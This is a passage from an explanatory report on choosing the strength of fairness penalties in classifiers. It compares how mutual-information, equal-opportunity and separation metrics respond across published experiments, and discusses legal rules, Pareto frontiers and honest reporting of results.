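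Penalising the true positive rate gap also reduced the selection-rate gap by more than a third, but penalising the selection-rate gap more than doubled the true positive rate gap. On Adult, the true positive rate penalty reduced the selection-rate gap much less, from 16.5 points without a penalty to around 15 at all three strengths Liu and colleagues tried (0.2, 0.8 and 1.4).

### Two measures of the same criterion

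Even metrics that are zero under exactly the same condition can respond differently to changes in the penalty's strength. Monnier and colleagues compared their penalty with one by Cho, Hwang and Suh, which also aims at independence but estimates each group's selection rate with a kernel. They again used the Adult data, this time with 20 groups formed from sex and a finer division by race. The "summed gap" adds up how far each group's selection rate is from the overall rate. Each strength is a fraction of that method's maximum.

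| | No penalty | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information penalty: accuracy | 0.846 | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| Summed gap | 1.10 | 0.610 | 0.541 | 0.191 |
| Mutual information | 0.0283 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| Kernel penalty: accuracy | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.676 | 0.602 |
| Summed gap | 1.10 | 0.021 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| Mutual information | 0.0283 | 0.32 (possible misprint) | 0.035 | 0.0054 |

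With the kernel penalty, the summed gap and mutual information appear to disagree sharply about the best strength. The summed gap is lowest at 0.5, where mutual information is highest, and mutual information is lowest at 0.9.

But the value of 0.32 can't be right if both rows describe the same decisions. With a summed gap of 0.021, no two groups' selection rates can differ by more than 0.021. Under that limit, mutual information is largest when some groups have a rate of zero and the others have a rate of 0.021. Even then it is at most 0.008 nats, whatever the group sizes, and the printed value is about 40 times that. Moving the decimal point one place, to 0.032, would still leave the value too high, but 0.0032 would be possible. The value of 0.035 at a strength of 0.75 is also slightly above its own limit of 0.033, so the two rows may also differ in how they were computed.

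Without the 0.32, the table no longer shows that the kernel penalty's two metrics are best at different strengths. The true mutual information at a strength of 0.5 is at most 0.008, so it could be lower than the 0.0054 at a strength of 0.9. Both metrics would then be best at 0.5.

At a strength of 0.9, the mutual information penalty gives lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), but the kernel penalty gives a lower summed gap (0.081 against 0.191). Which classifier is fairer therefore depends on the measure. Raising the mutual information penalty from zero to half strength cuts the summed gap by 45%, while mutual information barely changes. Changes in a few small groups could produce this pattern, because the summed gap counts all 20 groups equally while mutual information weights them by size.

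The kernel penalty's summed gap of 0.021 doesn't seem like much of an achievement, because accuracy at that point is 0.760, about the same as a constant classifier's. At higher strengths, the kernel penalty's accuracy is well below that.

The mutual information starts at 0.0283 in this comparison but at 0.0037 in the earlier sweep with eight groups. The smaller figure is hard to reconcile with other results on Adult. Liu and colleagues measured an unpenalised gap of 16.5 points between men and women, which alone implies about 0.02 nats, and combining sex with further attributes can't lower the mutual information. The eight-group sweeps probably use a different scale, so only the changes within each sweep are informative.

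### Mutual information and counterfactual decisions

Alongside mutual information, Incremona and colleagues measured a different kind of fairness, which is how a person's prediction would change if that person had belonged to another group. They could measure this because they had simulated the data. Their 50,000 simulated people had ten ordinary features and two sensitive attributes, and only two of the ten features depended on the sensitive attributes. The researchers changed the sensitive attributes, drew new values for the two dependent features, kept the other eight fixed, and compared the predictions.

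Here α is the penalty's share of the objective, so λ is α/(1 − α). These are the test results for a network with two hidden layers.

| α | λ | Mutual information | Accuracy | Average change in score | Share of decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0229 | 0.792 | 0.341 | 0.511 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0168 | 0.791 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0150 | 0.789 | 0.335 | 0.509 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.0150 | 0.789 | 0.315 | 0.508 |
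| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.0150 | 0.789 | 0.232 | 0.495 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.0113 | 0.787 | 0.153 | 0.438 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.0107 | 0.774 | 0.082 | 0.302 |

All three unfairness measures are lowest at α = 0.8, the strongest penalty in the sweep, but they fall at different rates. Mutual information falls by a quarter at α = 0.1 and has halved by 0.7. The share of decisions that flip has fallen by only 3% at α = 0.6, and most of its decline comes after that. The average change in score lies between the two, because a score can move without crossing the threshold.

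A second type of network, the FT-Transformer, showed the same pattern with a sharper drop. Its flip rate fell from 0.492 at α = 0.6 to 0.300 at α = 0.7, while its mutual information fell from 0.0128 to 0.0112.

However, a flip rate of 51% overstates how much group membership matters, because the test draws new feature values at random and two draws for the same group could also lead to different decisions. With two equal groups and an overall selection rate near one half, a mutual information of 0.0229 corresponds to a selection-rate gap of only about 0.21. Much of the flip rate therefore probably reflects how heavily the network relies on the two redrawn features. Selection rates can become more equal while the network still uses those features, but the flip rate can't fall far unless the network stops using them.

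The printed mutual information and accuracy are identical to four decimal places at all five strengths from α = 0.2 to 0.6, although the counterfactual results show that the networks differ. The adversarial method that Incremona and colleagues tested for comparison also repeats its figures over this range. These repetitions may come from how the researchers selected or recorded results, so the plateau in mutual information doesn't show that a stronger penalty had no effect there.

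Logistic regression responded later. Its mutual information stayed at 0.0184 up to α = 0.5, then fell to 0.0142 at 0.6 and 0.0128 at 0.7, with no change at 0.8. (The paper prints its accuracy under the heading for bias and the other way round.)

The same penalty behaved differently on real data. In the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high-level occupation, the two-layer network gave these results:

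| α | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0126 | 0.796 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.796 |
| 0.2 | 0.0097 | 0.776 |
| 0.5 | 0.0092 | 0.771 |
| 0.7 | 0.0083 | 0.758 |
| 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.749 |

On the census data, mutual information was again lowest at α = 0.8, but it fell by only 37%, compared with 53% on the simulated data, and accuracy dropped by almost five points. Incremona and colleagues recommend an α of about 0.7 as a good compromise for the simulated data and about 0.2 for the census data, a ninefold difference in λ.

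### Equal opportunity under a mutual information penalty

Liu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how a mutual information penalty affects equal opportunity, but they report these results at only one tuned strength per task. They cover four tabular datasets and one image dataset, each with two sensitive attributes. The table gives the tabular results in percentage points, without and with the penalty.

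| Task and attribute | Selection-rate gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | 16.5 → 0.7 | 8.4 → 12.5 |
| Income (Adult), race | 13.5 → 1.5 | 9.3 → 0.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), sex | 13.2 → 3.9 | 11.4 → 3.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 17.2 → 5.6 | 19.4 → 6.5 |
| Income (newer census), sex | 10.3 → 0.4 | 2.1 → 4.5 |
| Income (newer census), race | 10.1 → 0.4 | 7.4 → 4.3 |
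| Travel time (newer census), sex | 8.3 → 0.8 | 5.1 → 1.1 |
| Travel time (newer census), race | 9.3 → 1.6 | 6.2 → 1.2 |

The selection-rate gap fell in all ten rows, and the true positive rate gap fell in eight. The two exceptions both concern income and sex. In the image task, which was to predict whether annotators had labelled a celebrity as attractive, the true positive rate gap fell from 35.7 to 5.1 points between the sexes and from 18.4 to 1.8 points between age groups.

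The increase on the newer census data could be noise, because the gap of 2.1 has a standard deviation of 3.6 over the ten runs. But Han and colleagues measured an unpenalised gap of 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the same task, which makes a real increase more likely.

In both exceptions, the selection-rate gap was at least about twice the true positive rate gap before the penalty, which suggests that much of the selection-rate gap came from the difference in base rates. On Adult, removing that part probably reversed the true positive rate gap, so that it favours women, although Liu and colleagues report only absolute values. The photographs grouped by age had a similar ratio between the two gaps, but both gaps shrank, so a large ratio isn't enough to predict an exception.

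On the Adult dataset with sex as the attribute, precision under the penalty differed by 25 points between men and women, even though their selection rates differed by less than one point. Liu and colleagues don't report the difference in precision without the penalty, so it isn't clear whether the penalty raised or lowered it.

The paper that proposed the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty varied its strength on the Adult dataset from 0.0001 to 0.1. Accuracy was highest at 0.0001. The selection-rate gap was smallest at 0.05 and rose noticeably at 0.1, even though the penalty and the gap both measure independence. The gap was much less sensitive to the ordinary penalty on large weights. Increasing that penalty by a factor of 10,000 lowered the gap from 7.2 to 4.2 points, while increasing the fairness strength fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, lowered it from 6.7 to 2.8 points.

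*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also tested the Prejudice Remover on COMPAS, and again both gaps fell. For sex, the selection-rate gap fell from 16 to 12 points and the true positive rate gap from 18 to 8. For race, the selection-rate gap fell from 14 to 8.9 points and the true positive rate gap from 16 to 13. Accuracy fell by one or two points. The selection-rate gaps shrank much less than in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, possibly because this study used the same penalty strength for all its datasets instead of tuning it for each.

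An adversarial method in the same study gave less consistent results. For sex, it lowered the true positive rate gap from 18 to 15 points but raised the selection-rate gap from 16 to 17. For race, it lowered the selection-rate gap by one point but raised the true positive rate gap by two.

### Larger benchmarks

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, using nine fairness metrics and several penalties, including the Prejudice Remover. They concluded that the strength generally controls the trade-off between fairness and predictive performance, except in adversarial debiasing. HSIC gave the best trade-off of the methods they tested. They also advise stopping training only once the learning rate, the size of each training step, is low enough.

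Fairness metrics can disagree even without a penalty. On census data about employment, the unpenalised networks selected men and women at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.6 points, but the equalized odds gap was 10.8 points. The mutual information between decision and sex was already close to zero, so strengthening a penalty on it is unlikely to reduce the gap in error rates.

Han and colleagues also warn that some popular datasets are poor tests of fairness methods. In KDD Census, a large dataset, the selection-rate gap between racial groups was 1.35 points with a standard deviation of 1.17. Because the starting gap is so small, the smallest gap found in a sweep of penalty strengths would mostly reflect chance.

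*Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) reports results for 100 combinations of two tuning parameters in a method that transforms the data before another model makes predictions. As one parameter, β, rose from 0.1 to 100, the gaps in selection rates and error rates shrank, and group membership became harder to guess from the transformed data. But adjusted parity, the score that the study uses to compare models and select settings, got worse. Choosing β by adjusted parity would therefore tend to give a lower value than choosing it by either gap.

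Other benchmarks suggest that tuning the strength only slightly changes the best achievable trade-off. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic data generated under a privacy guarantee, using Adult, COMPAS and newer census records as the originals. For each method, it tried 25 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best trade-off on each of three fairness metrics. The resulting trade-offs differed only slightly from those under the default settings, and the general trends stayed the same. A developer can still get very different fairness gaps by choosing different points on the same trade-off curve.

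Evidence on language models is thin. The closest large study, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), covers image classifiers and large vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. It used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time and four fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds. But it tuned each method separately on each dataset, so its results don't show how the metrics change as a single penalty gets stronger. It also found that ordinary training choices, such as the optimiser, consistently affect the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The best penalty strength found with one set of training choices may therefore not apply to another.

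### Which metrics moved together

The next table includes both full sweeps of the penalty strength and comparisons at a single strength. The single-strength comparisons can't show whether a metric would have reversed direction at a higher or lower strength.

| Study and data | Penalised | Improved as well | Got worse or hardly moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamishima and colleagues, Adult | Mutual information with sex | Selection-rate gap | Efficiency of the trade-off, beyond λ = 15 |
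| Hertweck and Räz, three datasets | Independence | Separation | None reported |
| Hertweck and Räz, three datasets | Separation | Independence | Sufficiency (mixed) |
| Hertweck and Räz, three datasets | Sufficiency | Separation, on German credit only | Separation, on Adult and COMPAS |
| Monnier and colleagues, Adult | Accuracy differences | Selection-rate gaps, slightly | Equal opportunity |
| Incremona and colleagues, simulated data | Mutual information with two attributes | Counterfactual changes in score | Counterfactual flips, up to about α = 0.6 |
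| Liu and colleagues, five datasets (one strength) | Mutual information | Equal opportunity, in eight of ten cases | Equal opportunity, for income and sex |
| Liu and colleagues, newer census income (one strength) | True positive rate gap between the sexes | Selection-rate gap, by about 40% | None reported |
| *Towards Responsible AI*, COMPAS (one strength) | Mutual information | Selection-rate and true positive rate gaps | None reported |
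| *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, COMPAS | Group information in the transformed data | Selection-rate and error-rate gaps | Adjusted parity |

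## Choosing a strength when the metrics disagree

In the sweep with three thresholds, precision was most equal at the strict threshold, error rates at the medium one and selection rates at the lenient one. More data wouldn't change this, because the disagreement comes from the groups' different base rates. Someone has to decide which difference between the groups matters most, or how to trade one against another. There are several procedures for this, and they can lead to different choices from the same results.

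### Fixing one metric in advance

The simplest procedure is to choose a metric before training, write down the reason, and use the strength at which that metric is best. The reason should come from the purpose of the decision. A lender whose main worry is turning away people who would repay would choose equal opportunity, and therefore the medium threshold. An employer that distrusts its own past hiring records might choose equal selection rates, because they don't depend on labels. A court that reads risk scores as probabilities needs sufficiency, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group.

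Committing to a metric before running the sweep stops a developer from choosing whichever metric came out well and justifying it afterwards. But improvement on that metric can hide harm on others. When Monnier and colleagues penalised accuracy differences, equal opportunity got worse. People can also disagree about the purpose. ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS each had a defensible metric, and committing early to either one would hardly have persuaded the other side.

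### The American four-fifths rule

Sometimes an outside rule determines which metric to use. American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender with three thresholds were an employer, its selection-rate ratios of 0.40, 0.64 and 1.00 would mean that only the lenient threshold passed. It would pass even though only 36% of the people selected in group 0 were suitable, compared with 80% in group 1.

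The rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) hiring guidelines are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The guidelines cover disparate impact, which is unintended harm to a group from an employer's policy. The office objected that they make employers liable for unequal effects alone and pressure them to consider race. In its view, the law forbids only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

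Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October, a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had reached the White House for review. That description fits the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, but a proposal under review doesn't repeal them. The same month, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a disparate impact case was heading to the Supreme Court and might affect employment law.

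*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that we should judge any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires, and that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring to account.

Even in full force, the four-fifths rule doesn't determine λ. Under the traditional procedure that Knappenberger describes, plaintiffs show a significant statistical disparity, and the employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The developer's own records of a sweep over λ could provide that evidence if they show that a stronger penalty gives similar accuracy and more equal selection rates. The Office of Legal Counsel would require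 the alternative to be equally effective, so even a small loss of accuracy might rule it out.

### Setting a limit and maximising accuracy within it

A developer can also set a hard limit on a fairness metric and choose the most accurate classifier that meets it. With a limit of 0.20 on the selection-rate gap, the lender would choose the medium threshold, which is right 80% of the time. With a limit of 0.10, only the lenient threshold meets the limit, and accuracy falls to 73%.

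Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is easier to hold someone to, because it is a true-or-false claim about the classifier. Outsiders can check it and argue about it. If a developer announces only that training used λ = 3, an auditor can still measure the gap but has no promised level to compare it with.

Sweeping penalty strengths to meet a limit can also reduce accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty strengths spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 weakest left the average at 54% or less, and the six strongest pushed it to 75% or more. Of the six classifiers that met the requirement, the one closest to 70% was 74% accurate. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training, hit the target in 15 of 20 runs with different step sizes and reached 84% accuracy. Each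 run took about 5% longer. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable penalty, so a developer who uses a sweep should add more strengths around the point where the metric crosses the limit.

The number still needs a justification, and 0.05 is usually a convention. A hard limit also treats gaps of 0.049 and 0.051 as different, which may be a sharper distinction than the problem warrants. Several limits together may be impossible to meet. On the Adult dataset, for example, no classifier can keep the gaps in selection rates, precision and correct denials all within 0.05. When limits can't be met, the penalty strength in a Lagrangian method often keeps growing without settling, which gives some warning. And a classifier that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that penalties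 generalise no better.

### Combining the metrics with weights

Another option is to give each metric a weight, add up the weighted metrics and choose the penalty strength with the lowest total. This always produces an answer, and it forces the developer to write down how much each metric counts. But the answer also depends on the units. The table shows two sums for the lender, first of the absolute gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and precision, and then of the violations of independence, separation and sufficiency in nats.

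| Total | Strict | Medium | Lenient | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | Medium |
| Gaps, selection rates counted twice | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.54 | Lenient |
| Nats, equal weights | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.085 | Medium |
| Nats, independence counted twice | 0.128 | 0.068 | 0.085 | Medium |

With selection rates counted twice, the lender would choose the lenient threshold if it added gaps and the medium one if it added nats.

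Equal weights in nats have a stranger consequence. The independence and sufficiency violations always add up to the separation violation plus I(Y; A), so the total is

independence + separation + sufficiency = 2 × separation + I(Y; A)

The last term is constant, so a developer who gives all three criteria equal weight is minimising only the separation violation, probably without realising it. A constant classifier has no separation violation, so it also minimises the total. This may help explain why the network that Hamman and Dutta penalised for all three ended up with the same violations as a constant classifier.

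### Keeping every setting that no other beats

A more cautious procedure is to discard a setting only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Suppose a poor training run produces a classifier that, in group 0, approves 12 of the 20 repayers and 20 of the 80 defaulters. Its selection-rate gap is 0.18, the same as at the medium threshold, but it makes more mistakes and has larger gaps in error rates and precision. The lender can discard it without deciding which metric matters most.

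The settings that remain are called Pareto-optimal. Filtering this way is a good first step, but it often leaves too many candidates. The strict, medium and lenient thresholds all remain, because each is best on at least one metric. Adding metrics makes this worse, because a setting can remain by being slightly better on one of them, even by chance.

When only two quantities are compared, the surviving settings form a curve called the Pareto frontier. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, by the mathematician Shizhou Xu, studies the frontier between predictive information I(Ŷ; Y) and the separation violation I(Ŷ; A | Y). For each level of violation, the frontier gives the most predictive information a classifier can have without exceeding that level. Allowing more violation can't lower this maximum, because every classifier allowed before is still allowed.

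The frontier can have dents, however. Here are three invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Separation violation (nats) | Predictive information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.030 | 0.200 |
| Q | 0 | 0.100 |
| S | 0.010 | 0.110 |

S is Pareto-optimal, but no penalty can select it. If training maximises predictive information minus λ times the violation, S scores higher than Q only when λ is below 1, and higher than P only when λ is above 4.5. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty can reach only the points on the outer envelope of any trade-off curve, while a limit on the violation can reach the whole curve.

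### Mixing two classifiers

Xu fills the dents with randomisation. For each applicant, the lender draws a random number N that has nothing to do with the applicant. It uses P with a probability of one third and Q otherwise, and records which one it used. Because the draw is revealed, the output is N and Ŷ together, and the chain rule gives

I(N, Ŷ; Y) = I(N; Y) + I(Ŷ; Y | N)

N is independent of the label, so the first term is zero. The second term is the average predictive information of P and Q, weighted by how often the lender uses each. The separation violation averages in the same way. The mixture therefore has the same violation as S, 0.010, but more predictive information, 0.133. If the lender kept the draw secret, both quantities could be lower than these averages, and the mixture might not lie on the line between P and Q.

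Mixtures fill in the space between the original points. The upper edge of the filled shape consists of straight lines between pairs of points, so a mixture of two classifiers can reach any point on it or come arbitrarily close. The new frontier is concave, so each further cut in the violation reduces predictive information by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

Xu also proves a condition under which satisfying separation limits how informative a classifier can be. If the features don't depend on the group among people with the same label, and every label occurs in every group, then the best classifier with no separation violation is exactly as informative as the best one that ignores the group. Any more informative classifier must violate separation. The first assumption is strong, because features such as occupation usually reveal something about sex even among people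 with the same income. On the Adult dataset, though, an unpenalised network that wasn't given sex as a feature had almost no separation violation. Adding sex made the network more informative and less fair.

One objection to mixing is that two applicants with identical finances can get different answers because one drew P and the other drew Q. A third of the applicants also face P's full violation of 0.030, which is higher than the average. Using a single draw for a whole month would treat that month's applicants alike, but in some months all of them would face P.

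One defence of the lottery is that a fixed threshold also separates people with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, a difference far smaller than the classifier's own errors. A lottery at least gives both of them a chance. But this defence applies only to borderline applicants, and P and Q may disagree about others too. A lender that rejects lotteries can still compare its single classifier with the mixture to see how much predictive information it gives up.

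### The conditional penalty and its results

To trace the frontier in practice, Xu penalises a plug-in estimate of I(Ŷ; A | Y). The calculation uses average scores and is essentially the same as MIFair's for equalized odds. The new part is the scaling. The objective is

(1 − λ) × loss / (size of the loss gradient) + λ × penalty / (size of the penalty gradient)

with λ between 0 and 1. Without the scaling, the penalised networks in one experiment covered only a narrow, uninformative part of the frontier. But the scaling factors change during training, so there is no fixed objective. The proof that a stronger penalty can't increase the penalised quantity therefore doesn't apply here, although the measured curves were mostly monotone.

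The method comes with a guarantee about the estimate. For N hard decisions, the average overestimate is approximately

labels × (decisions − 1) × (groups − 1) / (2N)

For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, this is 1/N, or 0.001 nats for 1,000 people. If N is large enough, the estimate also stays within C√(ln(2/δ)/N) of its own average with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant C depends on the frequency of the rarest combination of label, group and decision, and the paper doesn't give its value. Quadrupling the number of people therefore halves the random error, but the size of that error can't be calculated without C. The proof covers only hard decisions, while training uses probabilities.

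The experiments compared this penalty with adversaries and several other methods, using the same small neural network and five-fold cross-validation. The table shows the best results among those where the two error-rate gaps average at most 0.01. Each decision is a random draw with probability R. AUC is again the percent chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

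| Data and attribute | New penalty: accuracy, AUC | Most accurate rival | Rival: accuracy, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | 68.0, 79.3 | Adversary | 72.5, 59.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 54.6, 69.7 | Fair Dummy | 52.9, 68.8 |
| Bank deposits, marital status | 83.0, 88.0 | Adversary | 88.1, 51.8 |
| Smiling in photographs (CelebA), sex | 54.5, 89.4 | InfoFair | 50.4, 50.0 |

The adversary reached 88.1% accuracy on the bank data, but none of its settings within the limit had an AUC above 51.8, so it must have predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. The classifier trained with the new penalty kept most of its ability to rank customers.

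The penalty did less well when scores were thresholded into decisions. On Adult, with a limit of 0.05, the penalised classifier's accuracy was 79.1%, against 79.0% for an unpenalised network that wasn't given sex as an input. On COMPAS, the best penalised setting within the same limit had an accuracy of 50.2%, against 57.9% for Fair Dummy, which trains its classifier so that an adversary can't tell real group labels from randomly drawn ones. The penalty seems better at equalising scores than at producing fair and accurate decisions.

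The method also extends to many classes and groups, but its results there are modest. In a task with 20 occupations and nine racial groups, its accuracy was 8.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing, when the fairness violation was at most 0.005 nats. An adversary modelled on FR-Train did almost as well as the new penalty.

### Looking for a bend in the curve

On the bank data, Xu found a sharp bend in the frontier. Allowing a very small violation preserved almost all the predictive information, but eliminating the violation entirely lost much of it. On Adult and COMPAS, the loss grew gradually. A developer can look for such a bend by computing how much the error rate rises per point of mutual information removed at each step of a sweep, and stopping before that ratio jumps. For the lender, moving from strict to medium raises the error rate by about 0.6 points for every point of mutual information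 removed, in the units used earlier, and moving from medium to lenient raises it by about 4.2, so the bend is at the medium threshold.

Choosing the penalty strength at the bend in the curve of accuracy against fairness avoids giving up a lot of accuracy for a small improvement in fairness. It also doesn't require deciding in advance how much weight to give each. But the bend only shows where further improvements in fairness start to require much larger losses in accuracy, and the classifier there may still be unacceptably unfair.

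A bend can also come from the choice of units. Suppose again that every reduction of 0.01 in the selection-rate gap raises the loss by 0.001. The loss is then a straight line when plotted against the gap. But mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so when the loss is plotted against mutual information, it curves and gets very steep near zero. With equal groups and an overall selection rate of 0.5, the loss rises ten times as much per nat removed at a gap of 0.01 as at 0.10. This could explain some of the steepness on the bank data, so it is worth plotting the loss against the gaps as well before trusting a bend.

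### A study of metrics for calibrating λ

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, September 2025) compares metrics for choosing the penalty strength. Its own penalties use distance covariance and handle several sensitive attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age.

They report the variance of the groups' average predictions divided by the variance of all predictions, because this ratio is easy to interpret. They don't use it to choose λ, since it is zero whenever the groups' averages match, even if the distributions of their predictions differ.

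They also rejected p-values from tests of independence, because p-values depend on the sample size. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, a common test statistic is 2N times the mutual information. Suppose the mutual information is 0.001 nats, which corresponds to a selection-rate gap of about 0.045 between equal groups. With 1,000 people, the statistic is 2 and the p-value is about 0.16, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 people, the statistic is 200 and the p-value is practically zero. A developer who raised λ until the result was no longer significant would need a much stronger penalty on the larger dataset for the same degree of unfairness.

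Lee and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' prediction distributions. As they define it, this equals the mutual information between the prediction and the combined group, so in effect they choose λ by mutual information while penalising a different quantity.

They first set aside 20% of the data as a test set. They train on 70% of the rest at each penalty strength, measure divergence and prediction error on the other 30%, and use plots of the results to choose a balance between the two. They then retrain on everything except the test set and evaluate the model once on the test set. To find a range for λ, they suggest starting near the unpenalised model's loss divided by its penalty, which makes the two terms similar in size.

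Even two measures of independence can favour different strengths. On COMPAS, the sensitive attributes were sex, ethnicity and age. One penalty measures dependence on the combined attributes, and it lowered the divergence from 0.194 at λ = 0 to 0.050 at λ = 10, 0.024 at λ = 40 and 0.021 at λ = 80. Another penalty also counts dependence among the attributes themselves, which training can't change. With that penalty, the divergence rose slightly from 0.0191 at λ = 40 to 0.0196 at λ = 80, while the variance ratio kept falling.

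Part of the remaining divergence may be due to chance. Three age bands, two sexes and four ethnic categories make 24 groups, and the validation set had about 1,500 people. If the scores were in only four bins, the overestimate calculated with the usual formula would be 23 × 3 / 3,000, or 0.023 nats.

For COMPAS, Lee and colleagues chose λ = 25 for the first penalty and λ = 10 for the second. They called the choice arbitrary because COMPAS has no formal fairness requirement. On the test set, the first penalty cut the divergence from 0.188 to 0.030 and accuracy from 66.3% to 63.2%. They chose stronger penalties for car insurance because they wanted more assurance of meeting anti-discrimination rules. The plots show the trade-off at each strength, but which strength to choose depends on the classifier's purpose.

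### Reporting more than the best number

A developer can mislead people without stating anything false by reporting only the metric that favors their choice. The lender could choose the strict threshold and report that it has the smallest precision gap, or choose the lenient one and report that selection rates are equal. A metric may also appear to improve by chance. If a penalty has no real effect and each of six independent metrics has a 5% chance of appearing to improve, the chance that at least one does is 26%. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers this figure, but trying ten strengths raises it.

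The first protection is to name the main metric in advance and report it alongside all the others, keeping the sign of each gap so readers can see which group it favours.

The second rule is to choose the strength on one part of the data and measure the result on another. The lowest gap in a sweep is partly luck, which doesn't carry over to new people. Lee and colleagues followed this rule. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* chose the best strength by its average on the test folds and then reported those same averages, so its results for every method are probably a little too good.

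A confidence interval helps the lender judge whether a classifier's true gap is within a limit. If a test set has 1,000 people in each group and approval rates are around 30%, the 95% interval extends about 0.04 either side of the measured gap. A measured gap of 0.03 is within a limit of 0.05, but the true gap could be 0.07. The whole interval is within the limit only if the measured gap is 0.01 or less.

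Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on which people were in the training data. The individual results are worth reporting because an average can hide failures. In Xu's thresholded results on Adult, the setting chosen for a limit of 0.05 had an average gap of 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.034 over five folds. Since the gaps can't be negative, at least one fold must have exceeded the limit to produce that average and spread. Repeated splits reuse the same people, however, so the spread between them doesn't show the full uncertainty about new applicants.

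### Whether degrees of mutual information have moral meaning

All of these procedures assume that unfairness is a matter of degree. There is a reasonable case for this, because exact independence almost never holds and developers need a way to say that one classifier is closer to it than another. For the same people and the same groups, a fall in mutual information from 0.03 to 0.003 nats means that decisions reveal far less about group membership and that the largest possible gap between groups is smaller.

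But while mutual information can rank the classifiers in one sweep by how much their decisions depend on the group, it can't establish how serious that dependence is. Doubling the mutual information corresponds to a gap about 41% larger, and there is no obvious reason to call that twice as unfair. The bank that approved 28% of a small minority and 50% of everyone else had about 0.001 nats, the same as two equally sized groups with a gap of 0.045. The measure also ignores which group is ahead and what is at stake, so a gap in loan approvals counts the same as an equal gap in who receives a blue bank card.

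The American legal dispute suggests a different view, that a gap between groups is evidence of a wrong rather than the wrong itself. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a gap matters if it suggests intentional discrimination, while Burrows holds that it matters because the screening tool may not measure what the job requires. On either view, a strong penalty could remove the evidence without correcting the wrong. A hiring tool that rejects qualified people for irrelevant reasons would still reject them, but at the same rate in each group.

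A related objection is that tuning λ distracts from improving the decision process. A sweep over λ holds the features, labels and available choices fixed, but a lender could collect rent records from people with short credit histories, or offer smaller loans instead of refusing. Better features can allow higher accuracy at every level of fairness, which no penalty can do.

Developers can reply that reform takes time, that the existing classifier keeps making decisions in the meantime, and that they need the same metrics to check whether a reform worked. Those are good reasons to pursue reform and adjust the penalty at the same time. The objection is strongest when even the preferred setting does harm. At the lenient threshold, selection rates are equal, but 32 of the 50 people approved in group 0 will default. A lender in this position should reconsider its loans before adjusting λ further.
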